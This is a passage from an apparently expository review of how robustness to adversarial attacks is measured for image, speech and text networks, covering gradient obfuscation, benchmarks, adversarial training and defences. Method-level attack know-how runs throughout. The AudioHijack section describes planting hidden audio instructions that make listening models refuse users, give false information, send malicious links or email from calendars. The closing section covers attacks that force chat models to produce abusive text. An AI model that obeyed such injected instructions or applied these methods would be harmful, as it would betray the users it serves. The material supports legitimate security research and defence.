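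A defence can stop a gradient attack without removing the network's weaknesses. Suppose a defender rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. Changing a value from 100 to 101 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't use it to choose a direction. But changing the value from 103 to 105 moves the rounded value from 96 to 112. Small changes to the picture can still cause large changes in the network's input, although the gradient no longer helps the attacker find them.

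Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this effect obfuscated gradients. They describe three ways in which it arises, and an answer to each:

- If a step such as rounding leaves no usable gradient, the attacker runs the defence as normal but substitutes a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- If the defence changes the picture at random each time, the attacker averages the gradient over many random changes.
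- If the defence uses such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

They tried these methods on nine defences from papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference for 2018. The defences' inventors had claimed that all nine resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Four of the six fell to 0% accuracy and the other two to 5% and 9%, within the limits on image changes that the inventors had chosen. Some inventors had combined their method with adversarial training, but these figures are for the method alone.

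The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of about 8 levels, and the other kept 15% at half that limit.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that an attack isn't working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
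- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A looser limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Each sign is a case where an attacker does worse with more freedom or information, or does no better than chance. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences show none of the signs but still appear strong because of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

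Lower numerical precision can also weaken an attack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks on CLIP models were significantly stronger with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Researchers who use 16-bit numbers to save memory could therefore overestimate how well a network resists attacks.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, described in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), so that researchers would no longer choose and tune their own attacks. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and the fourth tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradient. A picture counts towards robust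 accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

Combining attacks can lower measured robust accuracy even when the attacks are equally strong. If one attack makes the network misclassify pictures 1 to 30 out of 100 and another does so for pictures 21 to 50, each alone leaves 70% robust accuracy, but together they leave 50%.

In recent tests on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the choice of attack changed which of two networks looked safer. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for RobustBench networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a limit of 4 levels. One network kept 48.4% accuracy under 100 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Another kept 46.0% and 43.1%, respectively. The gap under AutoAttack is only seven photographs.

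AutoAttack isn't an adaptive attack, so it can also make a defence look stronger than it is. RobustBench therefore also records each network's lowest accuracy under any known attack. For example, a defence called MeanSparse changes the calculations inside a network already trained to resist attack. It seemed to help when tested with AutoAttack, until researchers attacked it using the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues had proposed in 2018.

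| Network before MeanSparse | Robust accuracy before | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network on CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| An earlier CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Best network on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the stronger attack left the network with lower accuracy than it had without the defence. The apparent gains of one to two points were an artefact of the test.

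### What adversarial training achieves and costs

Every leading network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard depends on adversarial training. In ordinary training, developers look for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. In adversarial training, they look for weights that keep it small even after an attacker has made the worst change inside the limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y)\right].$$

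Nobody can find the true maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent on each training picture. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten steps, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as usual.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved a good deal. On the leaderboard, Madry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% at 8 levels. The best network had reached about 66% by 2020, and in 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% using 300 million computer-generated training pictures. Their network was still first in April 2026.

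*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leaderboard's best ImageNet figure as 62.12% at a limit of 4 levels. This is also a MeanSparse network, and the figure comes from AutoAttack, so a stronger attack might well lower it. But some strong networks aren't on the leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims to beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points, using a very large network and about a billion pictures. The leaderboard's best had been about 59.6%, so the claim implies roughly 71%.

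The attack success rate, which is a network's loss of accuracy divided by its clean accuracy, is 21% for both the small-picture network and the ImageNet network. Their accuracies under attack, 73.71% and 62.12%, don't show that small pictures are safer than large ones, because the tests differ. The ImageNet test has a hundred times as many classes and a limit half as large, and its network starts from a lower clean accuracy, 78.80% against 93.68%.

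How much clean accuracy a defended network loses depends on which undefended network it is compared with. The best defended CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended one on the leaderboard, but the undefended network is smaller and was trained on far less data. Bunzel compares defended networks with the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet. The best defended networks are 5.8 and 12.2 points less accurate than these. He also compares networks of the same or a closely related design, and finds an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This can be a serious drawback for someone choosing a system, since the network makes these extra mistakes whether or not anyone attacks it.

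Developers can reduce the computation needed for training by using a one-step attack, but the network may suddenly lose its resistance to attacks with more steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed in this way about half the time. With an added safeguard, the method avoided this failure in all four runs on CIFAR-10, and a small network trained with it reached 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That is slightly better than earlier fast methods but below the best many-step method in the same comparison.

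Adversarial training also protects much less when the attacker can make larger changes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at several limits on the size of the change for a small CIFAR-10 network, again trained with a fast method.

| Limit (levels out of 255) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 | 44.4% |
| 12 | 30.3% |
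| 16 | 19.1% |
| 32 | 6.8% |

At 32 levels the network does worse than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. A speech network with a robust accuracy of 30% would look less safe than this image network does at 8 levels, but safer than it does at 16.

Athalye and colleagues note that training on L-infinity attacks alone gives only limited protection when the change to the picture is measured in other ways. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a later benchmark that tested 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each network, accuracy fell below random guessing. The 73.71% accuracy therefore applies only to an attacker who may change every value in the picture, but none by more than 8 levels.

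### How far scale could take image defences

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether bigger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network, the amount of data and its quality. In the simplest case, with perfect generated pictures, the formula is

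$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, $E$, remains however large they become.

The formulas helped the researchers train better networks. One with 79 million weights beat the previous record, set by a network more than three times its size, with the same amount of training computation. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. The 73.71% network needed a little over 10²¹. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and it assumes today's training methods, which could be improved. Still, it suggests that more computation won't be enough with those methods.

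Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some of the attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 pictures, out of 10,000 in the test set, that their best network had mislabelled under AutoAttack. Assuming that people would label all the other pictures correctly, the team estimated human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

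The attack behind that estimate was designed to fool the network, not the three people who then saw the altered pictures. An attack designed for human vision might lower their accuracy further. Some of their errors also had other causes. The estimate implies that they labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly. This was 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions, so they must have got at least a tenth of those wrong too.

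The team judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid, meaning people could no longer reliably see the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction can only raise the score, because nobody checked the 7,371 pictures the network had labelled correctly, some of which may also have been invalid.

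These results weaken the assumption that a pixel limit protects a picture's meaning better than limits on word swaps protect a sentence's. The attacks on pictures lowered people's accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points, compared with about 17 points for the attacks on reviews in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. However, the picture study used only three people, tiny pictures and a network that was unusually hard to fool. Attacks on such networks tend to add recognisable features of the wrong object, while attacks on undefended networks usually look like faint noise. The label check therefore matters for pictures too, especially when the network is well defended.

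## Measuring how easily speech networks are attacked

An attacker who has the weights of an undefended speech recogniser can usually make it output a sentence of the attacker's choice. Carlini and Wagner did this with every recording they tried on DeepSpeech, an open recogniser. OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on far more speech, is a little harder to control in this way. But in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) found that adding sound with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude made even the largest Whisper model get about a third of the words wrong. Whether speech networks look safer than image networks depends largely on whether researchers count chosen sentences or wrong words.

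### From a recording to a sentence

DeepSpeech receives a recording as 16,000 amplitudes per second. It cuts the recording into 50 frames per second and calculates how strong different frequencies are in each frame. A recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then gives each frame a probability for every letter, a space and a "blank" symbol. A decoder turns these probabilities into text.

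Whisper also starts from frequencies, but its encoder turns them into vectors, and its decoder generates the transcript one token at a time. Each token depends on the sound and on the tokens before it.

The input to a speech network can be attacked in much the same way as an image, because the attacker can calculate a gradient back to each amplitude. The output is very different, since DeepSpeech can produce up to 50 characters per second of sound. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly. An attack that got each word right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get a whole ten-word sentence right only about 60% of the time.

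### The loss for a whole sentence

An attacker who wants the transcript to read "cat" doesn't know in advance which frames should carry the "c". Developers face the same problem when training a speech network, because a transcript doesn't show when the speaker said each letter. DeepSpeech's developers solved it with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss that adds up the probabilities of all the ways to fit the letters to the frames.

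Each way, called an alignment, gives every frame one symbol. To read an alignment, the decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "c c blank a t t" becomes "cat". If $y^i_s$ is the probability of symbol $s$ in frame $i$, and $\Pi(p)$ is the set of alignments that read as the phrase $p$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x, p) = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p)} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}.$$

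Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the blank has a probability of 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. Three alignments read as "a": "a a" (0.16), "a blank" (0.24) and "blank a" (0.24). Their probabilities add up to 0.64. The empty transcript has only one alignment, "blank blank", with a probability of 0.36.

Different decoders can transcribe this recording differently. A greedy decoder follows the most probable alignment, which is "blank blank", and outputs nothing. A beam search keeps track of several alignments at once and can output "a", which is more probable overall. An attack designed for one decoder may therefore fail on the other.

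Carlini and Wagner searched for a change $\delta$ that made the chosen phrase $t$ probable while staying small:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \, L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x + \delta, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

The constant $c$ sets how much matching the phrase matters compared with keeping the change small. Each time they found a change that worked, they lowered the loudness limit $\tau$ and searched again. They tried ten wrong phrases on each of 100 recordings, and all 1,000 attacks succeeded, with an average distortion of −31 dB. A single attack took about an hour on one graphics card.

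The CTC loss keeps making letters more probable after they are already right, which makes the change to the audio larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried a loss that ignores a letter once it is more probable than any other. This cut the average distortion to −38 dB, less than half the amplitude reached with the CTC loss, but the attack was reliable only against a greedy decoder. With a beam search, the transcript often came close to the chosen phrase without matching it.

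The chosen output also affected how loud the change had to be. Making DeepSpeech write nothing needed a change below −45 dB, while making it write 50 characters per second needed one of −18 dB on average, which is more than twenty times the amplitude.

The one-step attack that often works on images could make DeepSpeech transcribe audio wrongly, but it failed to produce chosen sentences. Moving along the gradient lowered the loss at first, but the loss levelled off well short of the target. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the frequency calculation and the many passes through the recurrent network, which make DeepSpeech highly nonlinear. Testing both kinds of network with only one-step targeted attacks would therefore make speech networks look safer, although a longer search succeeded every time.

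### Hiding the change under louder sounds

People can often hear Carlini and Wagner's changes. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* used masking to hide such changes in an attack on Kaldi, a recogniser that is only partly a neural network. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) later used masking against Lingvo, a fully neural recogniser, in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

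They worked in two stages. First they found a quiet change that produced the chosen sentence. Then they removed the limit on its largest amplitude and penalised it only where people might hear it:

$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{net}}(x + \delta, t) + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{mean}_k \max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\big).$$

Here $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the change at frequency $k$, and $\theta_x(k)$ is the level below which the original recording masks it. The penalty is zero wherever the change stays below that threshold. The researchers raised $\alpha$ when the attack was working, to make more of the change inaudible, and lowered it when the attack stopped working. They found it too difficult to hide a large change from the start.

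The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings tested, each with a different target sentence about as long as the original. Eighty people recruited online then listened to samples through headphones.

| Question to listeners | Unaltered recording | Masked change | Carlini and Wagner's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this contain any noise? (share answering yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Is this identical to the original? (share answering yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

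Listeners who heard a single recording found those with masked changes hardly noisier than clean speech, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. When they could compare both versions, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the changes were hard to hear but not inaudible. None of these attacks still worked after simulated playback in a room.

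### Chosen sentences and word errors

Speech researchers usually measure mistakes by the word error rate. They count the words that the recogniser replaced ($S$), left out ($D$) or added ($I$), and divide by the number of words the speaker said ($N$):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

If someone says "turn off the alarm" and the recogniser transcribes it as "turn on the alarm", the word error rate is only 25%, although the meaning is reversed. A blank transcript scores 100%, and a nonsense transcript can score higher because added words also count as errors.

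Lingvo's results depend heavily on the choice of measure. On the 1,000 unaltered recordings, its word error rate was 4.47%, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the sentences without any errors. Under attack, it transcribed every recording as exactly the sentence the attacker chose.

Image researchers count any wrong label as a failure. If speech researchers counted any wrong transcript as a failure, Lingvo would fail on 41.4% of recordings even without an attack. Its accuracy under attack could not exceed 58.6%, so it would look less safe than the best small-image network, which scores 73.71%. Much of that gap would come from the difficulty of transcribing a whole sentence without a mistake.

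Carlini and Wagner, as well as Qin and colleagues, consider untargeted attacks on speech less interesting because they may only introduce a misspelling. Counting an attack as successful only when the network transcribes a sentence the attacker chose avoids this problem but makes the attacker's task much harder.

*TransferBreaker* (2026) argues for studying untargeted attacks. An attacker who wants to get past a moderation system or a keyword search only needs the transcript to be unreliable. A defence that guarantees the correct transcript also stops attackers from producing a sentence of their choice, but a defence that only blocks chosen sentences doesn't guarantee a correct transcript. Untargeted attacks are therefore the stricter test of a defence, as long as researchers report how many words were wrong.

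### Attacks on Whisper

Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of speech and works well despite background noise. Olivier and Raj tested whether this also protects it from attack. They used recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, to compare Whisper with a recogniser from the SpeechBrain project that was trained only on LibriSpeech.

They measured the size of each change by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the total strength of the speech with that of the added sound. A higher ratio means a quieter change. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at 40 dB the added sound has a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlini and Wagner's, which compare only the loudest samples.

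| Model | WER, no attack | WER, random noise at 0 dB | WER, untargeted attack at 40 dB | Chosen sentence forced | Average ratio for chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 17 of 17 | 37.0 dB |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| Whisper base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
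| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

For every Whisper model in the table, the attack caused slightly more errors than random noise with a hundred times the attack's amplitude. Whisper small handled random noise far better than the SpeechBrain model, but the two did about equally badly under attack. Whisper's wide training helped with noise but apparently not with untargeted attacks.

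Whisper large is the safest model when measured by the word errors an attack causes. But Whisper small is the safest against attacks that try to make the model output a sentence chosen by the attacker, and Whisper large does no better than Whisper tiny against them.

That reversal is uncertain, however. The small and large models differ by five recordings out of 17, which could be chance. The successful attacks on the large model also had almost twice the amplitude, relative to the speech, of those on the small one. Olivier and Raj write that they counted a chosen-sentence attack as successful only above 30 dB, but the averages for the medium and large models are below that, so those two counts may include attacks that their rule should have excluded.

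Whisper's multilingual models can also be attacked through language identification, which they perform before transcribing unless the operator has set the language. This step is an ordinary classification task, so the attacker only has to force one label, as with an image. Olivier and Raj did so on Whisper medium with 30 small steps and a change at 45 dB. The word error rate rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, and could reach 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. An operator who knows which language to expect could avoid this attack by setting it in advance.

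All these attacks need Whisper's weights, which are public. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that attacks built on another kind of recogniser had little effect on Whisper small, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%.

### One clip for any speech

Most of the attacks described so far need a separate calculation for each recording, so they can't be used on live speech. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead made one 0.64-second clip for each Whisper model and played it before the unaltered speech. Whisper's vocabulary includes a marker that ends the transcript. The clip makes Whisper output that marker first, so the transcript is empty.

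On LibriSpeech recordings that weren't used to make the clips, the clips made Whisper transcribe nothing for 97.8% to 99.7% of recordings, depending on the model. The researchers tested eight models, but not the largest one. A random clip had no effect. The few failures were mostly on long recordings, and even then Whisper left out much of the speech. The clips also worked on talks, television broadcasts and volunteers' recordings, with success rates above 92%. They were less reliable when Whisper was translating, with success rates against the medium model falling to between 10.5% and 50.7%, depending on the language.

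A person can still understand every word after such a clip, so in that sense it fits the definition of an adversarial example better than many word swaps do. But the clip probably sounds like static, and anyone listening closely could notice it. It is more like a sticker placed beside an object than a faint pattern over a photograph, so it would be fairer to compare it with image attacks that use stickers.

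In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) extend the idea to 13 open recognisers from four families. Their clips last about a second and imitate everyday sounds such as car horns or notification tones. On average, a clip forced a chosen transcript 93.4% of the time, whatever the person said next. The clips worked nearly as often when played through a loudspeaker. Another kind of clip, designed only to cause errors, raised the word error rate to 118%.

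By word error rate, that attack looks worse than silencing Whisper, which can't produce a rate above 100%. But silencing might well be worse for a deaf person relying on live captions, or for a moderator, because a garbled transcript at least shows that someone spoke.

The 93.4% is also higher than Olivier and Raj's success rates on most of the larger Whisper models. This doesn't mean that recognisers have become easier to attack, because Liu and colleagues let the attacker add an audible sound before the speech, while Olivier and Raj allowed only a quiet change to the speech itself.

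### Hijacking models that listen and answer

Audio-language models take sound and instructions together and reply in free text or speech. A user might give one a recording of a meeting and ask for a summary. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can alter the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask. The user is the victim, rather than the attacker as in a spoken jailbreak. The attacker also needs the model's weights, or those of a closely related model.

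The researchers tested their attack, AudioHijack, on 13 open models. For ten target replies, they altered a 15-second recording and tried it with 100 instructions that they hadn't used to build it. The replies included refusing the user's request, giving false information and passing on a malicious link. Averaged over the models, the attack worked in 84% to 94% of cases, depending on the kind of behaviour intended. Three other language models judged whether it had worked.

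They also tested three models that could use tools, such as web search and email. For these models, the averages ranged from 79% to 96%. The paper's abstract presents this range as the result for all 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour. The lowest average was for a two-step task, reading the user's calendar and then sending an email. One model, Voxtral-Mini, completed it only 59% of the time because it often asked the user for confirmation first.

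SpeechGPT was a clear exception among the 13 models, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. It converts sound into tokens from a vocabulary of only 1,000, and Chen and colleagues think this is too few for an attacker to make fine changes. Two other models that use sound tokens, each with a vocabulary of more than 16,300, were much easier to attack. This suggests that coarse input can make attacks harder even for sound. But converting sound to tokens also makes it impossible to compute the exact gradient, as rounding does for pictures, so the researchers had to estimate it. SpeechGPT may have been harder to attack partly because the estimate was worse for this model.

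The evidence that AudioHijack's changes are imperceptible is weaker than Qin and colleagues' evidence for theirs. AudioHijack disguises its changes as the echo of a room. Chen and colleagues report signal-to-noise ratios of about 29 to 30 dB, but they compare the altered recording with a version that already has an echo, so the ratios don't count the echo as noise. They measured sound quality automatically and did not test it with human listeners.

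The attack worked less often on longer recordings. On the smallest model, Gemma-3n, altering 15 seconds worked 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the success rate to 89%.

### What speech defences achieve

Adding random noise to the input, a form of randomized smoothing, is one of the simplest defences. Olivier and Raj tried it on Whisper base at two noise levels.

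| Whisper base | WER, no attack | WER, attack at 40 dB | WER, attack at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Less added noise | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| More added noise | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The lower noise level removed most of the damage but almost tripled the errors on ordinary speech. More noise made every result worse. The gains may also be overstated. Olivier and Raj describe the test as brief and don't mention averaging the gradient over many noisy copies, the method Athalye and colleagues used to defeat random defences for images.

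Simple processing also stops many attacks that weren't designed to survive it. Adding faint random noise undid Carlini and Wagner's quietest changes. When they designed the changes to survive the noise, the attack worked again, but the changes had to be about 10 dB louder. To survive MP3 compression, they had to be about 15 dB louder, or more than five times the amplitude. So DeepSpeech can still be attacked despite these defences, but the attack may be easier to hear.

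Adversarial training for large speech recognisers developed later than for image networks. In 2022 Olivier and Raj still described it as a promising direction for speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) examines recognisers that have had such training, and argues that attackers can search for a different voice that says the same words instead of adding noise. Training a network to resist small added sounds won't necessarily protect it against a new voice, much as training image networks against L-infinity attacks gives them only limited protection from other changes.

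Chen and colleagues tried five defences against AudioHijack. Three are detectors that give each recording a suspicion score. One reported measure of how well these scores separate attacked from clean recordings is the area under the curve, which is the chance that an attacked recording scores higher than a clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warn the model with examples of attacks | Success fell by less than 7 points for most goals |
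| Ask the model to check its own reply | Caught 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms |
| Hide part of the sound and see whether the reply changes | Area under the curve 0.71–0.85 |
| Distort the sound and see whether the reply changes | Area under the curve below 0.6 |
| Check how much attention the model gives the recording | Caught 93% of attacks; 98% of its alarms were correct |

The distortions come from WaveGuard, which compares a recogniser's transcripts before and after each distortion. Audio-language models don't produce transcripts in the same way, so Chen and colleagues compared the models' output scores instead. The poor result may therefore be weak evidence of how well WaveGuard works on an ordinary recogniser.

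Only the attention check did well. The attack works partly by shifting the model's attention from the user's instruction to the recording, and this shift leaves a trace inside the model. When the researchers weakened the shift to avoid detection, the check caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. Suppose the success rate fell from 90% to 80%, and detection didn't depend on whether an attack succeeded. The share of attacks that both worked and escaped detection would then rise from about 6% to 25%.

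False alarms would also matter more in use than in the test. If half the test recordings were attacks, the reported figures imply a false alarm on about 2% of clean recordings. In a service where one recording in a thousand is an attack, that rate would produce about 19 false alarms for each attack.

Another defence is to ask the user for a second recording. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* describes low-frequency sounds that people can't hear but that disrupt audio-language models, and it proposes doing this when the input looks unusual. A second recording recovers accuracy when the user can repeat a question, but this defence wouldn't help with a recording of a meeting that is already over.

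### How thin the testing is

RobustBench compares defended image networks using the same pictures, attacks and limits on how much an attack may change a picture. The speech studies differ in their recordings, attacks and limits, so their results are harder to compare.

| Study | Recordings | Attacker's goal | Limit or measure of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100, with ten targets each | Chosen phrase | Loudest sample |
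| Qin and colleagues | 1,000 | Chosen sentence | Masking threshold |
| Olivier and Raj | 75 | Word errors | Total strength or largest change |
| Olivier and Raj | 17 | One fixed sentence | Total strength |
| Raina and colleagues | 2,939 | Empty transcript | Length and amplitude of an added clip |

Small samples make some of these results very uncertain. Nine of the 17 attacks on Whisper small succeeded, a rate of 53%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 74%. For the best CIFAR-10 network, tested on 10,000 pictures, the interval extends less than one point either side of 73.71%.

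The samples are small partly because the attacks are slow. On Whisper medium, Olivier and Raj needed about two minutes per recording for an untargeted attack, which only aims to cause word errors, and 25 minutes to make the model output a chosen sentence. At that rate, testing 10,000 recordings on one graphics card would take two weeks for untargeted attacks and nearly six months for chosen sentences.

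## Measuring how easily text networks are attacked

Text networks can also be made to fail, but finding an input that works takes more searching than it does for images. Researchers cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by swapping words for near-synonyms. Chat models at first seemed much harder to attack. In a 2023 test, text attacks on the chat model Vicuna worked at most 8% of the time, while attacks through a picture worked every time, even on models built around Vicuna. Later results suggest that the text attacks failed mainly because their search methods were poor.

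### Estimating the effect of a swap

An attacker who has a text network's weights can calculate a gradient, but can't follow it in small steps as an image attacker does, because each change has to replace one token with another, and no other token is a small step away.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to estimate roughly what such a jump will do. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_b$ the embedding of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the loss $J$ is

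$$\Delta J \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_a} J.$$

Suppose each word's embedding has only two numbers, "good" is at (0.5, 0.2), and the gradient of the loss there is (2, −1). Replacing "good" with "fine", at (0.7, −0.3), should raise the loss by 2 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.9. Replacing it with "decent", at (0.4, 0.6), should lower the loss by 0.6. The attacker would try "fine" first, although the true effect may be quite different because the network isn't linear over that distance.

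The estimate is faster than testing every swap. A 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow about 600,000 single-word swaps. Testing them all would take 600,000 runs of the network, but one gradient calculation gives an estimate for every swap.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the HotFlip attack on a network that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters. It made the network misclassify more than 90% of the stories, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the network's answer from world news to science and technology.

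These typos only slightly reduced people's median accuracy at naming the topic, from 87.49% to 85.71%. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a much larger drop, about 17 points, for word swaps. The typos are easy to see but rarely change what a story is about.

HotFlip succeeded far less often against a network that reads whole words. The researchers allowed one or two words per sentence to be replaced, each with a similar word of the same part of speech. They found adversarial examples for only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those the network had labelled correctly.

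They suggest that character networks are more fragile because these networks compute a vector for any string of letters, so a typo can move a word's vector close to that of an unrelated word. In their network, "llps", a misspelling of "Alps", was closest to "lips". A network with a fixed list of words would treat "llps" as unknown. How a text network divides up its input can therefore affect how easy it is to attack. The 2% also reflects the tight limit on swaps.

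### Swapping synonyms without the weights

TextFooler doesn't need a gradient. *Is BERT Really Robust?* describes an attacker who can submit text and see how confident the network is in each label. The attack has four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the network's confidence in the correct label falls. The words that matter most come first, and common words such as "the" are left alone.
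2. For the most important word, list up to 50 words with similar embeddings. Keep those with the same part of speech that leave the sentence similar enough to the original.
3. Try each remaining word. If any of them changes the label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop.
4. Otherwise, use the word that lowers the confidence most and move on to the next most important word.

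The attack is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a swap. It still greatly reduced BERT's accuracy on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets.

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
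| Service reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The attack needed an average of 166 queries on the 20-word sentences, a tiny fraction of the number of possible versions. On the longer film reviews, it changed about 13 of 215 words. An older kind of network, which looks for short patterns of words, did even worse on those reviews, falling from 89.2% accuracy to 0.0% with only 3.5% of the words changed.

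These accuracies depend heavily on how loosely the attack defines a synonym. The attack that lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% had a success rate of 85.0%. Morris and colleagues reduced that rate to 13.9% by setting stricter limits on meaning and grammar, which would leave BERT with about 78% accuracy. The best defended CIFAR-10 network keeps 73.71%, so BERT would look much easier to attack than that network under the loose limits and slightly harder under the strict ones, even though nobody had trained BERT to resist attacks.

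### Text attacks that failed on chat models

By 2023 researchers had moved from attacking the labels that models assign to attacking the behaviour of chat models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model trained to be harmless stays harmless when an attacker searches for the worst possible input. They tried to make three open models write a chosen abusive phrase of one to three tokens. The attacker had access to the models' weights and could add up to 30 tokens before or after an ordinary question in the user's message.

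| Model | Stronger attack, before the question | Stronger attack, after the question | Weaker attack, before | Weaker attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (trained to chat only) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (also trained to be harmless) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

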